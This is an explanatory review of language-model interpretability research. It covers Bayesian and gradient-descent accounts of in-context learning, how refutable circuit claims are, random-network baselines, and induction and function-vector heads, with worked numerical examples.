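Suppose a Bayesian starts with no view about a coin's bias and sees three heads and one tail. The standard formula gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3, on the next flip. She then imagines that flip before forecasting the one after it. Her forecast rises to 5/7 if she imagines heads and falls to 4/7 if she imagines tails. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is still 2/3. A predictor that moved to 0.8 after imagined heads and 0.5 after imagined tails would average 0.7, so it would have become more confident of heads based only on its own guesses. Falck and colleagues call this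 an "introspective hallucination".

They show why the martingale property matters with a drug trial that has results for only 50 of its 100 patients. If a company asks a language model to fill in the other 50, the conclusion should not depend on which patient's result the model generates first, but it can if the model lacks this property.

Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models lists of observations to continue, then compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model. With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of the reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 generated flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a text version about symptoms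 and disease. They concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are the weaker part of this evidence. Falck and colleagues point out that a model may have a small chance of going off course at each step. If that chance is 1%, the model has a 22% chance of going off course at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100 steps. A good approximation to Bayesian inference could therefore fail the longer test. The bell-curve failures are harder to explain this way, because they appeared after 50 generated numbers and in most of the models.

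The test also assumes that the model treats the examples as exchangeable, which links the claim to the data. Falck and colleagues argue that a well-specified Bayesian model of independent examples would do so. But Xie and colleagues' theory concerns ordinary documents, where order matters, and their own small networks were sensitive to the order of examples. Someone could accept all of Falck and colleagues' results and still believe that language models do Bayesian inference over documents and treat a list of coin flips as an unusual document. This defence rules out very little, because some prior, however odd, will fit almost any sequence of predictions. The defender would have to specify the prior and what it predicts.

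### Replies to the martingale result

Later studies mostly examine how far and when models depart from Bayesian prediction, rather than whether they are Bayesian. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) looked at networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions. These also broke the martingale property slightly in the first few steps, by becoming a little too certain, and then stabilised. A strict pass-or-fail test would therefore reject even networks trained to be Bayesian.

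*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tested a Llama 3.1 8B model on questions of everyday knowledge. The model's answers drifted at first and then settled, so the paper describes the violation of the martingale property as "largely transient" on such questions. Falck and colleagues had found nearly the opposite pattern with coin flips, where short continuations mostly passed and long ones drifted. The two results involve different models and data, so the later one doesn't refute the earlier one. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, because a model can settle on a forecast quite different from the one it started with.

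*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, a reply from July 2025, defends a weaker claim, that the Bayesian description holds on average but not in each individual case. This may be right, but a failure on one prompt can no longer refute it. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian assumption by filtering out generated data that violate it. This filtering may help an engineer who needs estimates of uncertainty, but in a test of the assumption it would discard the evidence against it.

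*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the martingale property to measure how models revise their opinions after reasoning about a question. It fits a line that predicts the change in a model's belief from its initial belief. The slope is zero for a Bayesian, since only new evidence should change her belief. A positive slope means that the model tends to become more confident in what it already believed.

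The number of Bayesian accounts has also grown. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes versions in which a model performs a kind of topic modelling, or in which attention imitates a Bayesian predictor. Refuting one version doesn't automatically count against the others, so each needs its own prediction.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

A rival account goes one level down, from function to algorithm. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a transformer learns from examples in its prompt much as engineers train a network, by adjusting a small internal model to reduce its errors. A toy calculation shows why this is possible.

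Suppose the prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. A learner that predicts y = wx can start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. With a step size of 0.2, the new w is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the learner predicts 6.

An attention head can reach the same answer without computing w. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these products to weight the earlier answers. The result is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. The two methods agree exactly on any examples, as long as the head uses a simplified, linear form of attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers with linear attention on problems like this and found that they behaved very much like gradient descent.

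Both sums stay the same when the examples are reordered, which gives another prediction: order should not affect a model that learns this way. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues examined the claim for pretrained models in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order. On ordinary language tasks, the two methods changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues also objected that the earlier experiments had trained networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas a language model acquires this ability as a side effect of predicting text.

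Shen and colleagues left the general equivalence as an open hypothesis. Their results count against the simple version for the language models they studied, but don't affect the result for small linear transformers. A defender could propose another variant, such as one that processes the examples one at a time and so can depend on their order, but that would be a new claim with new predictions about which orders should help. The original claim could fail this test because it specified an algorithm, even though it didn't specify which of LLaMA's attention heads should carry it out. A rival component-level claim, that in-context learning is largely due to induction heads, has to be tested differently.

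### A fractal predicted in advance

Adam Shai and colleagues made an unusually specific prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024). They began with a hidden Markov model. The best possible predictor of its output would have to keep track of the probabilities of the Markov model's hidden states, and they call this set of probabilities a *belief state*.

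A generator with two hidden states, A and B, is enough to illustrate these beliefs. In state A it outputs 1 with probability 0.9, and in state B it outputs 1 with probability 0.1. After each output it stays in the same state with probability 0.7. An observer who starts out undecided will have one of four beliefs after seeing two outputs.

| Outputs seen | Probability that the generator is now in state A |
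|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.32 |
| 1, 0 | 0.37 |
| 0, 1 | 0.63 |
| 1, 1 | 0.68 |

The beliefs form two clusters, each a close pair. A third output would split each of the four points into another pair, and every further output would split the points again. The result is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and some generators produce two-dimensional fractals.

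Shai and colleagues calculated such a fractal from the generator alone. They then trained a transformer to predict the generator's output, without giving it the generator's hidden states, and looked for a linear map from the transformer's residual stream to the predicted beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A blob or a few separate dots would have counted against the claim.

The prediction was risky, but a linear map is a kind of probe, so the result doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs. The four values in the table equal 0.32, plus 0.31 if the latest output was 1, plus 0.05 if the one before it was 1. A probe could therefore recover all four from a network that only remembered its last two inputs. Longer histories make that recovery harder, but a fair test still has to compare the trained network with an untrained one.

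### How a circuit claim can pass

Claims about components seem open to refutation, because a researcher can change the named part. *Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does this systematically. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain differences between inputs don't matter to certain parts. The researchers replace each part's activation with one from another input that is equivalent for that part under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

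Under the hypothesis "a + b first", replacing the intermediate value for input (2, 3, 4) with the one for (4, 1, 7) should not change the output, because a + b is 5 for both inputs. In network 1, the swapped-in value is 5 and the output is still 9. In network 2, the swapped-in value is 1 + 7 = 8 and the output becomes 10, which refutes the hypothesis.

A vague hypothesis is as hard to refute here as it was in the case of the "foundation" neurons. If a hypothesis treats every difference between inputs as important, it permits no replacements and so cannot fail. With real models, performance also tends to fall only partially, so researchers have to decide how large a fall refutes the claim.

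In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand met the ideal standards, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The tests are useful because they can show in which respect a circuit fails, but more than one circuit may pass them for the same behaviour.

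*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem using a network with two internal parts. Parts A and B each copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking that the output stays correct. The table shows how each candidate circuit does on that test, and the output it predicts when an experimenter forces either A or B to 1 while X is 0. The real network outputs 1 in both cases.

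| Proposed circuit | Right on ordinary inputs? | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| B only | Yes | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | No | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

Three circuits pass the ordinary test, but only one describes the network completely. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the complete one and leaves a tie between the other two. Forcing each part to 1 shows which circuit is complete. It is easy to see which interventions to try in this network, but in a large one the backup routes may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them.

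In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues measured how common such ties are in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit in several places. Many incompatible circuits remained even after they kept only those that were both accurate and as small as possible. The claim "this circuit produces the behaviour" may therefore be true if it means that the circuit is sufficient, but false if it means that no other circuit is.

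### The same behaviour in early or late layers

Analysts cannot list every circuit in a large model, so they use a search procedure. This requires many choices, such as how to neutralise a component and how to score what remains. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much the circuit found depends on those choices. The study used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, the best-studied pairing of model and task in circuit research.

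Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of options, each taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen standard. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the results, attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components. The next most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to late layers and few components.

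Judged by layer alone, 47.9% of the circuits indicated early layers, 43.6% late layers and 8.5% middle layers. The probability that two randomly chosen analyses agree is therefore about 0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085², or 0.43, so two competent analysts would disagree about where the behaviour happens 57% of the time. When Mahale also required them to agree on the number of components, disagreement rose to 73.2%. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced that figure only to 59.4%.

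The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their connections in common, but different connections could still do the same job, so the circuits might be different views of one mechanism. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits gave correct answers on the same examples. Their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Circuit size explains a good deal of the conflict. The counts imply that about two-thirds of the circuits behind the most common statement had 10,000 connections, almost a third of the model's total. A circuit that large barely localises anything, so it is no surprise that it gives a different answer from one with ten connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only about layers, analysts disagreed 27.1% of the time. The disagreement rate for random circuits of matching size was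 38.2%, so the search procedures do find something real.

The study covers one model and one task, and 52% of the surviving results came from a single metric, but it shows how a component-level claim can escape refutation. If one researcher finds the behaviour in early layers and another finds it in late layers, the first can reply that the second used a different metric. Unless they agree beforehand which metric is right, neither result counts against the other.

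### Explanations of random networks

If a method finds an explanation in every network, its results aren't evidence for any of those explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

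The paper collects similar cases from AI. Researchers have obtained plausible saliency maps, probes, SAE features and circuits from networks with random weights, and have fitted algorithms to such networks with unrestricted alignment maps. It proposes running the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

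where B is the number of copies. With 100 copies, if none matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which would normally be too high to rule out chance. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied the test to three claims based on probes. In BERT, probes at every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes at the same layer of randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech beat those on randomised networks only in the middle layers. The result was more favourable for the claim that a language model represents where places are in the world. Probes on Pythia-160m could already predict latitude and longitude fairly well from the vectors for the place names alone. Adding random layers made the prediction worse, while the trained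 layers improved it, clearly so by the end of the network.

These results refute the claim that BERT's layers compute information about sentiment, but not the weaker claim that BERT contains it. Much of that information is present in the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers. Beating a random network is also an easy test. In the network with parts A and B, each of the two incomplete circuits would beat most random networks.

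### Pass marks fixed in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical pass marks before analysing a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. One mark limited how far the proposed description's outputs could differ from the network's, and another limited how far their weights could differ. The other two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing components.

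The network missed the pass mark for outputs, with a difference 1.74 times the permitted size. McCann reported this as a near miss and traced most of it to the network's uncertainty about how deeply the brackets were nested. The network met the other three marks easily, but McCann explains that these passes are trivial. The description was an annotated copy of the network, so its weights matched by construction. McCann's first method for predicting the effects of changing components had done badly, with predictions that were negatively correlated with the measurements in three of five networks. Its replacement agrees with the measurements by a mathematical identity, so that test could not have refuted the claim either.

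McCann used the description of one network to predict the behaviour of others trained from different random starting points. The outputs usually matched, but correlations for the effects of changing components were only 0.52 to 0.69, below the pass marks set in advance. These failures led McCann to hypothesise that separately trained networks hold similar information in rotated coordinates. The hypothesis passed a further test on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, but worked well once McCann had rotated their activations to match. Without fixed pass marks, McCann could have called 0.69 a good correlation and would have had less reason to look for the rotation.

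### Wording that matches the evidence

Some claims are hard to refute because their wording goes beyond what the experiment tested. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which runs from association through intervention to *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened in one particular case. They apply it to the refusal example from the previous section, in which a model declines harmful requests.

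| Evidence | What a researcher may conclude | What she may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| For one harmful answer, a known change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in this case | It would work for other inputs |

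Circuit research has the same gap. If removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour on the tested prompts, the researcher still hasn't shown that the behaviour depends on that circuit alone. The example with parts A and B shows how easily that claim can be wrong. A claim limited to the effect of that kind of removal on those prompts is better supported and easier to refute, since a colleague can repeat the experiment.

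Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which explanations fit their evidence equally well. For the network with two parts, an honest report after the ordinary test would list A alone, B alone, and both together as possibilities. A later experiment can then rule some of them out. Naming only A would look more precise, but readers would not see that the choice was arbitrary.

### What makes a claim refutable at any level

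A claim is refutable if researchers state, before the experiment, which result on which inputs would count against it, and if at least one serious rival, such as another algorithm, another circuit or a random network, would produce that result. "This head matters for indirect objects" doesn't qualify. A researcher could predict that swapping the head's output between prompts with the names in opposite orders will reverse the model's answer in at least 80% of 500 new cases, and that swapping the outputs of other heads in that layer will reverse it in fewer than 10%. For a function-level claim, she could predict that a model's forecast for a coin will stay, on average, within 0.02 of its starting value while the model generates 25 more flips.

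Both predictions depend on assumptions beyond the claim itself. The prediction about the coin assumes that the model treats the flips as exchangeable. The prediction about the head assumes that no other head takes over when its output changes, and that a swap between these prompts fairly isolates what it does. If a prediction fails, a defender can always blame one of these assumptions, and may be right. This defense can be tested if the defender says how the model treats the flips instead, or names the head that took over, and derives a prediction from that.

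Function-level claims usually depend on assumptions about how the model interprets its data, while component-level claims depend on assumptions about how to intervene and measure. The problem with the Bayesian account came from a single assumption, which critics and defenders could state in a sentence. A circuit found by automatic search can depend on seven or more technical choices, and Mahale's results suggest that changing them often changes the conclusion. Detail makes a claim easier to refute only if the researcher has also fixed those choices.

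## Induction heads: component detail that yielded general lessons

Induction heads are the best-known circuit that taught researchers about many other models. An *induction head* is an attention head that predicts repetition. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the head makes B more likely to come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found such heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and worked out from its weights how they operate. Researchers have since found similar heads in much larger models, and engineers test new architectures on the same kind of task. There is weaker evidence that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in large models.

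### How two heads continue a pattern

An attention head makes two separate calculations. The first compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position in the text so far, to determine how much attention each one gets. The second determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to, and how this changes the model's prediction.

Suppose a model has read "red fox meets hen red" and has to predict the next word.

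1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* copies the identity of each word to the position after it. The residual stream at "fox" now contains a mark that means "after red".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "red" that matches the mark "after red".
3. Only "fox" has that mark, so the head attends mainly to "fox".
4. The head copies "fox" to the current position, which raises the score for "fox" as the next word.

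The table assumes that a matching mark scores 4 and everything else scores 0. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score.

| Position | Word | Mark from the first layer | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | None | 0 | 1.7% |
| 2 | fox | After "red" | 4 | 93.2% |
| 3 | meets | After "fox" | 0 | 1.7% |
| 4 | hen | After "meets" | 0 | 1.7% |
| 5 | red | After "hen" | 0 | 1.7% |

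When there is no earlier match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do almost nothing. The rule doesn't depend on what the words mean or how often they occur together. To check this, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

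### Why one layer is not enough

The next word should be "fox" after "red fox meets hen red" and "hen" after "red hen meets fox red". In a one-layer model, the key at "fox" contains information about "fox" but not about the word before it. The two texts contain the same words, so if we ignore word positions, a head in that model gives each word the same attention in both. Its output is then also the same, so it can't be right in both cases. A head in an earlier layer has to add information about the preceding word first.

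Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one. In *K-composition*, the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys, and in *Q-composition* it changes the queries. Both affect where the later head attends. In *V-composition*, the earlier head's output changes the information the later head copies. In the two-layer model, the only substantial composition was K-composition between a single previous-token head and several induction heads.

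The weights also supported this account. If a head matches and copies tokens, its matrices for those two steps should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that a token matches itself and raises its own score. The induction heads were at the positive extreme for both matrices. Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof.

One-layer models can also copy, but more crudely. They learn rules of the form "if 'keep' appeared earlier and the current word is 'in', predict 'mind'". Reading the weights revealed a characteristic mistake. If one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", then attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whatever the current word is. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in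 the weights, though they did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions. Someone who knew only that the model had learned common phrases would not have predicted these errors.

### The same algorithm in GPT-2

Other models can carry out the induction algorithm with different wiring. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence of a second arrangement in GPT-2. In the example, an earlier head at the second "red" would find the first "red" and copy its position number, 1. The induction head would then add one to that number and attend to position 2. This is Q-composition, since the earlier head changes the query but not the keys.

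The algorithm-level claim "it finds the earlier match and copies what followed" is true of both designs, but the component-level claim that a previous-token head marks the keys would be wrong for heads that use the GPT-2 design. GPT-2 can use this design because, unlike the other models in the study, it adds position information to the residual stream.

### Two scores for finding induction heads

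Weights are much harder to read in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head has to attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*) and make that token a more likely output (*copying*).

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for the first property. For a sequence of N random tokens followed by the same N tokens again, the score is

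I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. For the sequence A B C A B C, N is 3 and the sum has two terms. One is the attention from the second A to the first B, and the other is the attention from the second B to the first C. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues measured how much a head raises each token's logit, took the share of the increase that goes to the attended token, and rescaled that share to run from −1 to 1. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching identifies induction heads more cleanly than copying does, because earlier research had found that nearly all heads can copy. Elhage and colleagues similarly found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model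 were copying heads.

Some heads that pass the test on random tokens can also match by meaning. Olsson and colleagues describe three such heads in a 13-billion-parameter model.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier text word for word | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps to translate between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches lines that follow the same pattern | 0.69 | 0.94 |

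The study tested the third head on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model had to write the number, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines in the right category. Heads like this matter to the larger claim because word-for-word repetition could hardly explain how a model learns a new task from its prompt. But they are hand-picked, and the translation head's copying score of 0.20 makes it marginal under the study's own definition.

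### A sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to find out whether induction heads account for in-context learning in general. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so it should be lower for later tokens if the model uses what it has read.

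In every model with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly, from below 0.15 before about 2.5 billion training tokens to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and then stayed nearly constant. An advantage of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Heads with high prefix-matching scores formed in the same period, and overall loss fell unusually fast, leaving a visible bump in the training curve. The one-layer model had neither induction heads nor the bump.

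The changes in individual predictions, both improvements and new mistakes, also fitted the induction algorithm. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in many ways, and induction heads may be only one of the results. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. They replaced each key with a mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens:

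new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns, for each head, the proportion s in which to mix a token's key with the previous token's key. The key at "fox" now contains part of the key for "red", so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, in-context learning improved suddenly in one-layer models, and the improvement came earlier in two-layer models. This is evidence against the idea that one-layer models lacked some other ability that requires depth. It doesn't show that larger models have no other mechanisms.

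### Graded evidence

The most direct evidence came from ablations, in which Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time and measured the change in in-context learning. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models, partly because the compute required rises quickly with model size. The next table shows how they graded their evidence.

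| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and the mechanism |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

The simple description of the circuit was incomplete even in a small model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication in two-layer models alongside the paper. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's usual benefit remained. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token preserved 99% of the benefit. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches preserved about 65%, and matching the last two tokens as well added another 10%, which left about a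 quarter of the benefit unexplained.

### Heads that encode the task

In-context learning can mean falling loss over a long text, which Olsson and colleagues measured, or *few-shot learning*, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two depend on different heads. Few-shot learning depended most on *function vector (FV) heads*, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate.

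Suppose a prompt contains "hot: cold" and "big: small", then asks about "fast". The right answer, "slow", appears nowhere in the prompt, so a head that only repeats earlier tokens cannot supply it. A head that passes on something like "give the opposite" could help. To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then insert that average into a prompt whose answers they have shuffled so that the examples no longer teach anything. The FV score of the head is

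p(correct answer, with the average inserted) − p(correct answer, without it)

If inserting the average raises the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.35, the score is 0.25.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores (induction heads) and the 2% with the highest function vector scores (FV heads) in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the same was true of a typical induction head's FV score.

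This relation could make an ablation study misleading, because removing induction heads may also remove some of the model's ability to encode the task. In a first experiment, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type in each ablation. They removed 1% to 20% of all heads by replacing each one's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

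| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the advantage of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | Little more than removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows with size |
| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | A large fall, especially in bigger models | The smaller effect in those models |

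In the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so a researcher who studied only that model would have had no reason to expect the difference. Most of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the fact that they explicitly chose to measure falling loss rather than few-shot accuracy. Their claim becomes much less plausible only when readers apply it to few-shot learning.

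The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens. The result isn't circular, since they used different tasks to choose the FV heads and to test the models. But the gap might have been smaller if they had chosen induction heads by their effect on answers too. Because they spared the heads that do both jobs, the experiment also can't show whether matching and copying help those heads encode a task.

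Their training results suggest the two mechanisms are connected. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores early in training, but no induction head started out as an FV head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still form.

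### Ablations in later models

More recent research supports the result about few-shot learning but finds a larger role for induction heads in some models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a grown one, which gained layers during training, and a looped one, which runs some of its layers more than once. In all three, removing FV heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. Removing a larger share of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing FV heads soon levelled off as the text went on, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, induction heads mattered more than FV heads for predicting later tokens.

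A claim about which heads matter therefore has to specify the model, the task and the part of the text. Even for plain repetition, the best-scoring heads may not be essential. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured gain from induction, depending on the model. The loss was only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, where other heads could compensate.

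Larger groups of heads were much harder to replace. Removing 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads, a group in which induction heads were concentrated, destroyed 97.1% of the gain, while removing 443 of the other heads destroyed 2.9%. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences when the researchers removed every induction head. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but remained above chance.

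These results limit what an engineer can do with a list of induction heads. Disabling the top five in GPT-2 large would barely affect repetition, and a group that includes 43% of a model's heads barely narrows down where the behavior happens. A high induction score shows what a head does on random tokens, but the engineer also needs to know whether the model depends on that head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests this by silencing the most induction-like 2% of heads in each layer and comparing the damage with the effect of silencing the same number of random heads.

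### Associative recall as a test of architectures

The algorithm also became a test for architectures that have no attention heads. In an *associative recall* task, a model reads pairs such as "a 4, b 7, c 2", then sees "b" and has to answer "7", which is the same A B … A → B pattern. Researchers can generate unlimited examples and test a small version of a new architecture on them before training a large one. H3 (2022) and Mamba (2023) were both tested on artificial tasks of this kind, including one named after induction heads.

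H3 and Mamba are built around *state-space models (SSMs)*, which read a text in order and summarise it in a memory of fixed size. They need less computation and memory than transformers on long texts, because a transformer keeps information about every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. However, a fixed memory limits how much text a model can copy. For example, each random letter from a 32-letter alphabet takes 5 bits to store, so no procedure can reliably copy more than 20 such letters from a memory of 100 bits.

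*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) cites two results on how much copying and recall matter. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) confirmed in theory and in experiments that state-space models (SSMs) have difficulty with exact copying. *Zoology* (Arora and colleagues, 2023) attributed most of the performance gap between attention models and gated convolutions, another efficient design, to associative recall. Associative recall resembles a toy task, but it helped explain a difference between language models on ordinary text.

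### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues looked in trained models for the parts responsible for this gap. Multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark require a model to know the answer and retrieve its letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads work together on the retrieval. A *gather head* condenses each option into the vector at the end of its line. An *aggregate head* then attends mostly to the line with the right answer and brings its contents to the position where the model answers.

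The researchers removed the model's later layers until only those needed for MMLU were left. They kept at most one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers and measured accuracy. They also tested the model on questions that require knowledge but little retrieval from the prompt.

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
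| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so each head was useless for this task without the other. The full model might depend on them less, since the layers the researchers removed could have contained substitutes, as GPT-2 large does for its induction heads.

Bick and colleagues found the same two-step mechanism in two SSMs. SSMs have no attention heads, but their calculations can also be written as a table of weights between positions, so the researchers used "head" for any part that moves information this way. The SSMs' heads shifted less sharply from one token to another than attention heads do, and the SSMs needed more of them for similar performance. One of the models, Llamba-8B, learned partly by imitating Llama 3.1 8B, which may explain why it uses the same mechanism. The other, Falcon-Mamba-7B,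 is therefore better evidence that the mechanism arises independently.

In 2025, Arora and colleagues found instead that transformers retrieve information by associating keys with values, while SSMs retrieve it directly. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of networks with at most three layers, trained on artificial tasks. If they are right, a small artificial task can show that an architecture struggles with recall without showing how a large language model performs recall.

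The component detail also helped with an edit. When Bick and colleagues replaced a single gather-and-aggregate component in a trained SSM with attention, the model's MMLU score rose much more than when they placed attention anywhere else. An engineer who knew only that SSMs are poor at recall could have decided to add attention but would not have known where to put it.

### What carried over to other models

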